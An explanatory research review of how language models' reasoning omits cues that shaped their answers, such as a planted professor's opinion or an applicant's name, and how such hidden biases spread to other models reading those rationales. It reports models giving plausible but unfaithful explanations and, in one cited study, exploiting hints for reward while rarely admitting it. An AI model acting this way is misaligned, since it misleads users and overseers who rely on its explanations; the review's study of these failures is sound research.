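# How hidden biases pass between language models through their explanations

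## When a model's explanation leaves out what drove its answer

A language model's explanation of its answer can omit something that influenced the answer. For example, a remark about an expert's opinion or the name at the top of a job application can shift the answer without appearing in the explanation. People pass these explanations on to colleagues, to other models that check the work, and to software that merges the output of several models. A second model that reads the explanation may then adopt the shifted answer, even though it never saw the remark or the name. Researchers have measured these omissions since at least 2023, but have spent much less effort studying how they affect the next reader.

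Suppose a multiple-choice question asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one when both have been lying in the same room. Option A is that the metal has a lower temperature, B that metal has a higher specific heat (a gram of it needs more energy to warm up), C that metal conducts heat better, and D that metal reflects more light. A model that sees only the question picks C, which is correct. If someone adds before the question that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, the model picks B. The model justifies this by claiming that metal absorbs a lot of energy before it warms, so it keeps drawing heat from the hand, and the hand feels cold. It doesn't mention the professor. The explanation is wrong, because metals have a lower specific heat than wood, but it reads like an ordinary textbook answer.

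The spoon example is invented, but the sentence about the professor is close to one that researchers have put in front of hundreds of test questions. A professor's opinion would ordinarily be evidence for an answer, but in these experiments it isn't, because the researchers choose the letter themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, for instance, draws it at random from the three wrong options. That makes the sentence a *cue*, a feature of the input that shifts a model's answer without being a good reason for the shift. The answer the cue points to, here B, is the *cued answer*.

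### Faithfulness and plausibility

A model's *chain of thought* is the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. Developers of so-called reasoning models use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, to make these chains long. A model may also write an explanation after it answers, and some services show readers a summary instead of the raw chain. A *rationale* is any text, including all of these, that supports an answer and that someone passes on.

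A rationale is *faithful* if it reflects what caused the answer, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. The explanation about the spoon is plausible, at least to someone who does not remember the specific heat of wood. On the usual reading it is unfaithful, because the professor's remark changed the answer and the explanation does not mention it. A model can also mention the remark when it had no effect on the answer, which makes the explanation look more candid than it is.

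A reader can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it closely. The spoon paragraph would look the same if the model had picked B with no professor in the prompt. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change the input and see whether the answer changes, so studies of faithfulness run the same question at least twice.

### Unverbalized bias

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, turn this into an exact definition for yes-or-no decisions. Take a concept *c*, such as an applicant's religion, and write each input *x* in two versions: *x*⁺, which promotes the concept, and *x*⁻, which diminishes it, with everything else the same. The model decides on both. Where the two decisions agree, the pair gives no evidence of influence. Where they differ, the pair is *discordant*. Let *D*⁺ be the set of inputs for which the model accepts *x*⁺ and rejects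 *x*⁻, and *D*⁻ the set for which it does the reverse. The concept is an *unverbalized bias* of that model if two conditions hold:

1. **Causal influence.** *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ differ in size by more than chance would produce. If the decisions merely wobbled, flips would go both ways about equally often, and McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, measures how far the counts depart from that.
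2. **Non-verbalization.** Among the discordant pairs, the share in which the model's reasoning cites *c* as a justification stays at or below a threshold τ, which Arcuschin and colleagues set at 0.3.

Here, an explanation "cites" a factor even if it only paraphrases or dismisses it, for example by calling religion "not a factor". Copying a detail from the application without using it does not count. "Bias" here means a systematic shift in decisions, whether or not anyone would call the shift unfair.

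Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, received two versions of a loan application with identical finances and a different sentence about religious affiliation. It rejected one and approved the other. It described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but said in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 approvals. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed between versions.

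Arcuschin and colleagues ran seven models through hiring, loan and university admission tasks. An automated procedure proposed concepts that might influence the models' decisions and tested each one by rewriting inputs into paired versions meant to differ only in that concept. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured female candidates without citing gender, and five favoured candidates with names that readers associate with Black Americans. The hiring shifts were mostly around 3 to 5 percentage points, which is not large, and side effects of the rewriting may have contributed to some of them. A quality check threw out 42% of the proposed concepts because the paired versions differed in more than the concept, and it will have missed some such cases. Still, similar shifts in gender and race appeared in all three tasks and in models from several companies, so faulty rewriting is unlikely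 to explain the whole pattern.

Models also differ in how much they disclose. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related concept in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, mentioned it in 67.5%. Under the definition, a concept that a model mentions often enough does not count as an *unverbalized* bias, even if it still shifts the model's decisions. This explains only part of why Grok's list of biases is short. Of 30 concepts that Arcuschin and colleagues flagged in the other six models, 10 dropped out for Grok because it mentioned them and 17 because their effect on its decisions was not statistically significant.

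*Towards Agentic Failure Analysis*, a short diagnostic study from 2026, distinguishes *susceptibility* (whether injected material breaks an answer that was correct before) from *acknowledgment* (whether the reasoning contains a recognizable reference to that material). In thousands of trials with grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost equally susceptible, at 1.3% and 1.2%, but their acknowledgment rates were 13.0% and 75.0%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. Because the injected material broke only about one answer in eighty, the acknowledgment rates mostly describe trials in which the model still got the problem right. They also count passing references, which are weaker than citing the material as a reason for the answer.

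### How often the text mentions the cue

The experiment with planted cues goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features to the prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts they attributed an answer to an authority, and in others they arranged the worked examples so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. As Young recounts, these features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought contained no mention of them.

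At first, reasoning models seemed better at disclosing what influenced their answers. In early 2025, *Inference time compute more faithful a research note* used GPT-4o to judge whether models that switched their answer after a cue acknowledged the cue in their reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, often scored 0%, and other non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct did about as badly. Reasoning models from the Qwen and Gemini families acknowledged the cue considerably more often, though the rate varied widely by type of cue.

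Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, whose figures became the usual reference. They planted six types of hint in questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is no sign that the model has disclosed the hint. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the exploit in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

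Young repeated the exercise in 2026 on twelve models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Young excluded a hint that only reordered the options, since it adds no text for a model to mention, which left 10,276 influenced cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

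| Model | Hint acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge (%) | Hint acknowledged, phrase search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | 80.2 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9 | 67.4 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 |
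| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 |

Young's rates are much higher than Chen and colleagues', but the difference shouldn't be read as progress over time, because DeepSeek-R1 is in both studies and its rate rose from 39% in Chen and colleagues' to 74.8% in Young's. Young explains the gap by noting that the newer hints are more explicit, the judge applied a broader idea of acknowledgment, and the hosted model may have changed. The choice of judge also matters within Young's own data, where Qwen3.5-27B's rate is 30 points higher under one judge than under another.

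The professor hint shows where some of that disagreement comes from. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, found acknowledgment in 53.9% of the cases that this hint had influenced, while the phrase search with its panel found it in 97.3%. The search counts any phrase such as "the professor believes", but the judge also required the chain to present the answer as depending on the hint. So most of these chains seem to mention the professor, and about half to present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. A later reader of those chains would still learn about the hint. By the judge's count, acknowledgment was lowest for hints about the model's own earlier answer (35.5%) and highest for hints that involved breaking a rule, such as a leaked answer key (79.4%).

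By the stricter count, 3,115 influenced cases lacked an acknowledgment. Set against the roughly 29,900 runs with a text hint, that is about one run in ten in which the model moved to a wrong, planted answer and wrote a chain of thought that did not credit the plant. (Young makes no deduction for answers that would have changed on a second run anyway, so the true share is probably somewhat lower.)

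All of those figures concern the raw chain of thought, which most readers don't see. Young also ran a cruder keyword count separately on the chain and on the final answer text. Hint-related words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a keyword count can't establish that. Final answers leave out most of what the chain contains, so brevity could account for much of the difference. Whatever the reason, people who receive only the answer text will often see no sign of a hint that appeared in the chain.

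Summaries also make it hard to compare old models with new ones. The developers of the GPT, Gemini and newest Claude models show only a summary of the reasoning, not the raw chain. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, the chain may not have mentioned it either, or the summarizer may have dropped it. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested eleven recent models on science questions that each could usually answer correctly. It added a simple hint towards a wrong option and counted how often each model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. After subtracting how often the model gave that answer with no hint, the results ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. But the gpt-oss-120b figure is based on raw chains and the GPT-5.5 figure on summaries, so they do not measure the same thing.

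Dhoot's data confirm, across more models, that following a hint and failing to mention it are separate tendencies. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but ranked in the middle for failing to mention them. GPT-5.5 failed to mention them most often but was only moderately likely to follow them.

### The incompleteness objection

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think it is a mistake to count a missing hint against an explanation, as the discussion so far has done. A model's computation runs in parallel across many layers and positions, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of words. Putting the computation into words requires compressing and selecting, so some real influences will always be left out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may therefore be *incomplete* but still reflect the model's reasoning accurately in everything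 it includes. On this view, researchers who count mentions measure whether the model reports a factor they care about, which is worth knowing but is different from faithfulness.

The paper first reproduces the familiar result that, across three small models, three question sets and three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the explanations influenced by a hint failed to mention it. The paper then applies other tests to the same explanations. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain was contributing something. In many settings more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. Another test makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps and checks whether the answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at least half of the chains that the test could cover contained a step whose unlearning changed the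 answer.

Their most original argument uses repeated sampling. If the hint goes missing because the text is selective, then the model should mention it in some other attempt at the same question. Zaman and Srivastava generate 128 responses to each question and keep the *n* responses that give the hinted answer. Of these, *c* mention the hint. The measure *faithful@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* responses, drawn from the *n*, mentions it:

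faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the result is an average over questions. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16. The two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares beside the answers, the small models' curves hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the contrast as support: for some hints the models can produce a disclosing explanation and often don't, and for others they seem unable to produce one.

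A model can score close to 0.9 even when few of its explanations mention the hint. Suppose 40 responses give the hinted answer and 4 of them mention the professor. Faithful@1 is then 0.10, and faithful@16 is 1 − (24 × 23 × 22 × 21)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 0.88. A model that leaves out the professor nine times in ten would therefore score almost as well as gemma did. The formula rises with *k* whenever even one response mentions the hint, so the rising curve is not evidence for incompleteness over occasional luck, although Zaman and Srivastava suggest it is. The flat curves are more informative because they show that responses almost never mentioned some hints.

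The counts of hint mentions are also unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava checked the model that judged whether a response mentioned the hint and found a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so most of the mentions it reported were false and it missed most of the real ones. They repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on a stricter set of explanations without any hint words, and those conclusions held. They don't report repeating the faithful@k test this way, though a few false mentions among many samples can raise its score considerably.

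Their main distinction, between omission and fabrication, still holds despite these problems. An explanation can leave out a cause and still describe real steps, so a researcher who wants to know whether chains of thought reveal anything about a model's computation should not treat every omission as a fabrication.

Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer or was added afterwards makes very little difference to a reader who never saw the cue. If Zaman and Srivastava are right about the spoon, the model did reach B through the argument from specific heat, perhaps because the professor's remark biased a series of small steps along the way, as the title *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests. Alternatively, the model may have chosen B first and worked out the physics afterwards. The paragraph could be word for word the same in both cases, and a second model that receives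 it would see an argument for B with no mention of the professor. Even if one of fifteen further attempts had mentioned him, that wouldn't help a reader who receives only one explanation.

Zaman and Srivastava also propose a practical standard that an explanation should contain enough for an outside observer to reproduce the model's prediction. They grant that an explanation can meet this standard and still omit the hint. In the spoon example, an observer who reproduces the prediction answers B.

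## What counts as passing a hidden bias to another model

Suppose someone pastes the paragraph about specific heat into a second model's prompt, below the question about the spoons, and leaves out the remark about the professor. If the second model answers B, the professor's opinion may have influenced it through the paragraph. But one answer isn't enough to tell, because the model may instead have copied the letter, or it may be a model that would have answered B without the paragraph or followed any paragraph it was given.

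Call the model that saw the cue the *source model* and the one that receives its text the *reader model*. The source sees a question *x* with a cue *c* and writes a rationale *r*. The reader sees *x* and *r*, but not *c*. The *transmission effect* is the difference between two probabilities:

P(reader gives cued answer | *r* written with *c*) − P(reader gives cued answer | *r* written without *c*)

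Both terms use the same question, cued answer and reader instructions, and differ only in whether the source saw the cue. In the second term, the source writes a rationale for the answer it reaches without the cue, and the reader reads that rationale. Each probability covers every rationale the source writes in that condition, whichever answer it supports.

Estimating these probabilities takes many runs, because models often answer the same prompt differently. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions three times each, in exactly the same way. Of all the pairs of answers to the same question, 22.4% disagreed.

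### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Without the professor's remark, the source argues for B in 20% of its runs. With the remark, it does so in 35%, a shift of 15 percentage points. The reader answers B 90% of the time after an argument for B, 5% of the time after an argument against it, and 30% of the time with no rationale. Its overall rates are then:

- source without the cue: 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 5% = 22%
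- source with the cue: 0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 5% = 34.75%

The transmission effect is 12.75 points, a little less than the source's own shift of 15. Changing the side the rationale takes shifts the reader's answer by 90 − 5 = 85 points, and 85% of 15 is 12.75.

This shortcut works only if the cue changes how often the source argues for B, not how well it argues. The cue might also weaken the source's arguments against B. If that led the reader to choose B 10% of the time after reading them, instead of 5%, the reader's overall rate of choosing B in the cued runs would be 38% and the effect would be 16 points. The reader would then have shifted further than the source, even though the reader never saw the cue.

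Comparing the cued runs against runs with no rationale would show a rise of only 4.75 points, from 30% to 34.75%. That understates the damage, because an ordinary rationale from this source would have lowered the reader's rate to 22%.

Keeping only the rationales that argue for B would give a far larger number, but it would measure how persuasive an argument for B is. The reader chooses B 30% of the time with no rationale and 90% of the time with one of these, a rise of 60 points. The source argues for B in a fifth of its runs even without the professor's remark, so the rise would still be 60 points if the remark had no effect on the source.

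### A measured case with one model in both roles

Zaman and Srivastava measured nearly the same quantity, using the same model as source and reader. The model wrote one chain of thought with a hint in the prompt and another without it. They then gave it the unhinted question with each chain and compared the probabilities it assigned to the hinted answer. In causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect, this difference is the *natural indirect effect*. They also measured the *natural direct effect* by adding the hint to the question while keeping the chain written without it. When the reader is a separate model, it is never given the hint, so the hint can affect its answer only through the chain.

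The indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets with the professor hint. The effect can also be negative. When the hint was a metadata tag, the chains Qwen-3-32B wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely than its ordinary chains did.

### Selection after the fact

Zaman and Srivastava used only rationales that did not mention the cue. That makes sense in a study of hidden influence, since a reader who learns of the professor's opinion can discount it. But it also makes the comparison uneven. The filter removes some of the cued rationales and none of the uncued ones, because the source can't mention a cue it never saw. Which cued rationales it removes depends on how the source reacted to the cue.

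Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the same mistake with an imaginary trial of a civics class. The class makes some students more interested in politics, and a researcher then compares voter turnout only among students with low interest. Those who took the class and still have little interest are the hardest to engage, while those who didn't take it include many whom the class would have made more interested. The class may therefore appear to reduce turnout even though it didn't. Montgomery and colleagues show that the error can be of any size and in either direction, and they found the practice in 35 of 75 articles with experiments that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2014.

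In the invented example, 35 of every 100 cued rationales argue for B and 65 argue against it. A source might mention the professor mostly when its answer differs from his, or mostly when it matches. The table compares the result in each case with the uncued rate of 22%, assuming that the reader responds only to the side a rationale takes.

| Cued rationales that mention the professor and drop out | Rationales left (for B / against B) | Reader's rate of B | Apparent effect (points) |
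|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 / 65 | 34.75% | 12.75 |
| 5 for B, 30 against | 30 / 35 | 44.2% | 22.2 |
| 25 for B, 5 against | 10 / 60 | 17.1% | −4.9 |

The cue has the same effect on the source in all three rows. The filter can even make an effect appear when the cue has none. If the source gave 20 rationales for B and 80 against, with or without the remark, and the filter removed 30 of those against because they mentioned the professor, B's share would rise by about 9 points, from 20% to 29%.

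An experimenter should therefore report transfer both for all rationales and for only those that omit the cue. The first figure measures the causal effect of the source having seen the cue, but it includes rationales that mention the cue to the reader. The second covers the rationales most likely to mislead a reader, but it mixes the cue's effect with the effect of filtering. The two figures will be close if the source rarely mentions the cue. If they are far apart, the experimenter has not established how much of the transfer was hidden.

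Some selection is harmless. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* recommends measuring the variables used for selection before randomization, so it would be fine to report easy and hard questions separately if someone had graded their difficulty before adding any cue. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate the size of a bias from all the paired applications, without filtering out those where the reasoning cites the concept.

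At the other extreme, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, chose 40 questions on which a hint had worked. For each question, they hand-picked one chain of thought that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then transplanted it into a prompt that didn't contain the hint. This method can show how such a chain steers a model, but not how often a hint produces one.

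The choice of hinted answer can also introduce selection. Zaman and Srivastava drew the hinted letter from the options that the model had not chosen without the hint. The unhinted chain of thought therefore never led to the hinted answer, and a switch to that answer counts as an effect of the hint even if a trivial change to the prompt would have caused it. Drawing the letter before the source model has answered anything avoids this.

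### Four lookalikes

Most rationales state their conclusion, so the reader may copy the letter and ignore the argument. The formula rightly counts this as transmission, because the professor's remark did change the letter, but the argument played no part in passing it on. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) met this problem in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* when they measured how much explanations help an observer predict a model's output. They called an explanation *leaking* if the observer could predict the output from the explanation alone. They estimated that about 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset leaked, and about 97% in another. Their score averages the observer's improvement separately over leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the mean of the two averages.

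Without a control like this, an empty explanation can outscore real ones. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) included a dummy explanation that only named the class the model had predicted. In tests that hid the class labels from the observer, the dummy scored higher than every real explanation method.

In a transmission experiment, the cue affects which answer a rationale states, so sorting rationales by whether they leak the answer would be selection after the fact. It is safer to give the reader only the answers in one condition and to delete the stated answer from every rationale in another. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used a separate model for this kind of deletion in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*

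The results of the two tests need not sum to the total effect. If the reader in the invented example picks B 70% of the time when it receives only the letter B, and 10% of the time when it receives only another letter, the letters alone carry 15 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 9 points. If arguments without their stated answers produce rates of 75% and 10%, they carry 9.75 points. The sum, 18.75, exceeds the total of 12.75 because either the letter or the argument is often enough by itself to make the reader pick B.

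A reader may also favour the cued answer before it reads any rationale. Its *prior* is how often it gives each answer when it sees only the question, and can be measured by asking the question without a rationale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* suggests that priors often dominate an observer model's predictions, whatever explanation it gets. The prior is present in both terms of the transmission effect, so it can't produce a difference by itself, but it can hide one. If a reader already picks the cued answer 95% of the time, a rationale can raise that rate by at most five percentage points.

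Names on job applications need more care because the reader may have the same preference as the source. If the reader sees the applicant's name, it can reproduce the shift without the rationale, so the experimenter has to remove the name from the reader's copy of the application.

Readers also change their answers without any new information. Hao and colleagues took questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. The copies changed their answers in 37% of 5,200 cases. When they could see each other's answers, they changed in 47% of cases, but more than half of those changes came from copies that had also changed without seeing the others' answers. Anyone comparing only the answers before and after would have attributed all the changes to the other copies' influence. The rate of change without seeing other answers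 was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so it has to be measured separately for each model.

Some models follow almost any reasoning they are given. Pal and colleagues gave five reasoning models chains of thought written by one another. They used no biasing cues and deleted the stated answers. On a set of medical calculations, the models agreed with one another 25% of the time without a shared chain and up to 66% of the time with one, sometimes on the same wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the calculations right with an empty chain, but only 24% with chains from a much smaller model.

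*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports a similar result. A Llama model's reasoning improved a judge's predictions of that model's own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. The reasoning therefore mostly conveyed information about the task rather than about the model that wrote it. Comparing cued rationales with uncued ones removes this general influence, because both kinds have it.

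*Thought Virus* reports that bias can also spread between models through text whose meaning is unrelated to the bias. One test for this is to reword the argument and check whether the effect remains.

### Controls for a clean experiment

Besides the rationales written with the cue, the reader should answer the same questions under five other conditions:

- **No rationale.** The wording should match the other conditions as closely as possible. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when they asked it to answer again and 16.7% when they asked it to reconsider.
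- **A rationale written without the cue.** This supplies the second term of the formula. It has to come from the same source model, with the same instructions and length limit.
- **The bare answer.** The experimenter takes the letters from the cued and uncued rationales themselves, so that B turns up as often as it does in the full texts.
- **A rationale with its answer removed.** The same editing has to apply to cued and uncued rationales. It can't rule out copying altogether, because a text that argues against A, C and D still gives B away.
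- **A correct rationale.** For the spoons, this is an explanation of how metal conducts heat away from the hand. If the reader picks C after this one and B after the one about specific heat, it is following whichever argument it gets. If neither rationale moves it, a transmission effect near zero may only mean that this reader ignores rationales, and another reader might still pick up the bias from the same text.

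## How a hidden cue shapes the reasoning text

Once the professor's remark is removed from the prompt, any remaining influence must be in the text the source model wrote. It might come from one bad step, such as the false claim about the specific heat of metal. It might be spread over many sentences, none of them wrong enough to notice. Or the argument might be harmless, and the influence might come entirely from the final answer, B. Deleting the bad step would fix the first kind of text but do almost nothing for the other two.

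### Cutting a chain of thought at every sentence

Macar and colleagues searched for the bias by copying longer and longer pieces of a cued chain of thought into a prompt without the cue. Their model was DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model with public weights. It answered MMLU questions 100 times as they stood and 100 times with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the cued answer by more than 10 percentage points, with one hand-picked chain for each that left out the hint, and then did the following:

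1. Cut the chain after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on to the end.
2. Put each piece into a prompt with the same question and no hint, in the place where the model's own reasoning would go.
3. Let the model continue from there to an answer 100 times, and count how often it gives the cued answer.

A chain of 30 sentences takes 3,000 continuations and produces a curve with 30 points.

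The curves usually climbed gradually along the chain, whereas a single decisive sentence would have caused a jump. If the hint had made the model write something plainly illogical, the same model without the hint should have noticed and corrected course, and the curve would have stayed low. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Macar and colleagues call the influence "smooth and cumulative". They also found that inserting a single sentence from elsewhere into a chain tends to have little effect, which is consistent with this gradual influence.

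Across all the chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had the hint. Reasoning models tend to write "Wait" just before they check something they have written, so the hint probably works in part by making the model check its reasoning less. In the spoon example, the missing sentence might be "Wait, doesn't wood have the higher specific heat?" A reader can't find such an omission by inspecting the text.

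An invented example shows how small shifts add up. Suppose the reasoning about the spoons has eleven steps. At each step the model brings up something in favour of either B or C, and it answers with the side that came up more often. Without the professor's remark, it favours B at each step 40% of the time, independently of the other steps, and answers B in about 25% of its runs. If the remark raises the 40% to 50%, the model answers B in half its runs. A shift of 10 percentage points at each step has raised the share of B answers by about 25 percentage points. Yet a particular chain with six steps for B and five for C is only about 1.5 times as likely with the remark as without it, so a reader who sees only that chain can hardly tell whether the model was given the remark.

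### Fabricated evidence and bare assertions

The professor's remark names an answer without giving a reason, but other cues include one. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared the two kinds of cue by adding one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence was either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare statement that the same option was correct. The model from the transplant experiment picked that option 63% of the time after the fabricated claim and 73% after the bare statement.

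They then ran their own transplants on 40 chains, 20 for each type of cue, all of which ended in the cued answer without mentioning the cue. They cut the chains every four sentences and continued each piece 30 times. The cued answer reached a rate of 50% at a median of 35% of the way through the chain with fabricated evidence, compared with 72% with a bare assertion. Averaged over the whole chain, the typical rate of the cued answer was 56% for fabricated evidence and 24% for bare assertions.

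A likely reason is that a fabricated clinical claim gives the model something to reason from straight away, even in a chain that never repeats the claim, while a bare assertion gives it only an answer to reach. If so, a reader model that received just the first half of each chain would pick up much of the bias from the fabricated claim but little from the assertion.

In this study, the two models with readable reasoning left the cue out of 2% to 19% of their chains, depending on the model and the cue.

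Both transplant experiments lack an important control, chains that reached the same wrong answer without a cue. If the model had reached B through an ordinary mistake, with no professor in the prompt, transplanting pieces of that chain would also raise the rate of B, because its reasoning leads to B. The researchers selected only chains that ended in the cued answer, so some rise was almost guaranteed. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that the late rise after bare assertions may just mark the point where models ordinarily commit to an answer, and the same doubt applies to the curves for the professor's hint.

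The curves show that reasoning text can lead a model to the cued answer without mentioning the cue, and that a single sentence is rarely responsible. It is still unclear whether cued chains reach their answers differently from ordinary mistaken ones. The count of "Wait" is better evidence of a difference, since it was compared between chains written with and without the hint.

### Which sentences appear for which name

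An applicant's name is a less direct cue than a professor's opinion about the answer. Macar and colleagues studied how names influence the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, when it decides whether to interview someone for a mid-level IT job. They took their prompts from earlier work by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks. Each résumé had four versions that differed only in the applicant's name, which readers would associate with a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. Macar and colleagues kept eight résumés on which the model's decision varied from run to run. On average, it favoured an interview 46.3% of the time. The model wrote 500 chains of thought for each combination of résumé and name.

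The researchers then restarted every chain once from each of its sentences. They replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and sorted sentences with similar meanings into clusters. The effect of a cluster *C* is the average change in the chance of a yes when the model writes a sentence from it:

Effect(*C*) = average over sentences *i* in *C* of [P(yes | chain up to *i*) − P(yes | chain up to *i* − 1)]

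Restarting a chain once says almost nothing about a single sentence, but the average over a cluster takes in many chains.

A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes on all eight résumés, by as much as 7.5 percentage points. The sentence "So maybe he's too senior" lowered it by 2.7 points on one résumé. On another, a remark that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points, although it's hard to see why that should count against anyone. Macar and colleagues name overqualification as one of the most common themes that push the model towards a no, but "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the chance of an interview on four résumés.

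They next compared the chains for Black women with those for white men, the two groups whose results differed most. Sentences that helped a candidate tended to appear more often for Black women, which matches the direction of the bias Karvonen and Marks had reported. For example, the reminder about the interview was more frequent for Black women on six of the eight résumés. But the correlation between a cluster's effect and the difference in its frequency was only 0.25, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The remark about being bilingual, for example, was also more frequent for Black women even though it hurt them.

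Macar and colleagues also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the name's influence ran through the text. The name changes which sentences the model writes, and those sentences may change the decision. The analysis compares the full gap in interview rates between the two names with the estimated gap between chains that contain the same kinds of sentence. The reduction, as a share of the full gap, is the mediated share, which averaged 77.5% across the eight résumés. If Black women received interviews 10 percentage points more often, for example, about 7.75 points of that gap would be associated with differences in which sentences appeared. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

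The 77.5% share comes from a regression on the finished chains, without any resampling, so it may count sentences that only announce the decision as causes of it. Macar and colleagues point out that chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" end in a no 99% of the time, although the sentence has almost no effect because the earlier text has already determined the decision. In a regression, such a sentence would still appear to influence the decision. If the clusters included sentences like this, 77.5% overstates the reasoning's contribution. The distinction matters less for a reader model, since a sentence that announces the decision also passes it on.

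### Nudged reasoning and post-hoc rationalization

Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. On their account, the model does reason its way to an answer, but the hidden cue slightly shifts many choices along the way, such as which fact to recall, how to present it, and whether to go back and check. The older account is *post-hoc rationalization*, in which the model settles on the cued answer and then writes reasoning to support it. Macar and colleagues concede that their results partly fit the older account, because the model does produce arguments for the cued answer.

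Variation between runs supports the nudging account. A model performs the same computation every time it gets the same prompt, up to the first word of its reasoning. If it then says yes in some runs and no in others, the prompt alone did not determine the decision. But Macar and colleagues kept only résumés on which the decision varied, and their method doesn't work without this variation, so they studied the cases where nudging is most likely. When the model accepts a résumé every time, the decision may well be fixed before the reasoning begins.

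They also argue that hints leave the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time, which suggests that hints mildly bias real reasoning. This is weaker evidence, because a model that decided at the start whether to follow a hint could also ignore most hints.

Zaman and Srivastava used the *logit lens* to look for traces of the professor inside the models. This technique translates a model's intermediate calculations into the words they most resemble. In chains that never mentioned the professor, words such as "Stanford" and "professor" still appeared in those calculations near the word "answer", at turns such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. The nudging account would predict this, because an argument can change direction at these places. The technique can't show that the hidden words had any effect there, and Zaman and Srivastava call it coarse.

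Their three-dots test partly supports the older account, because even in the setting where the three small models' chains mattered most, about 40% of the chains made no difference to the answer. They repeated the test with two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-3-32B. When the hint was a metadata tag containing the answer, almost none of the chains affected the models' answers, except for Qwen on one of the two question sets. When the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the correct options in worked examples, up to 72% of the chains affected the answer.

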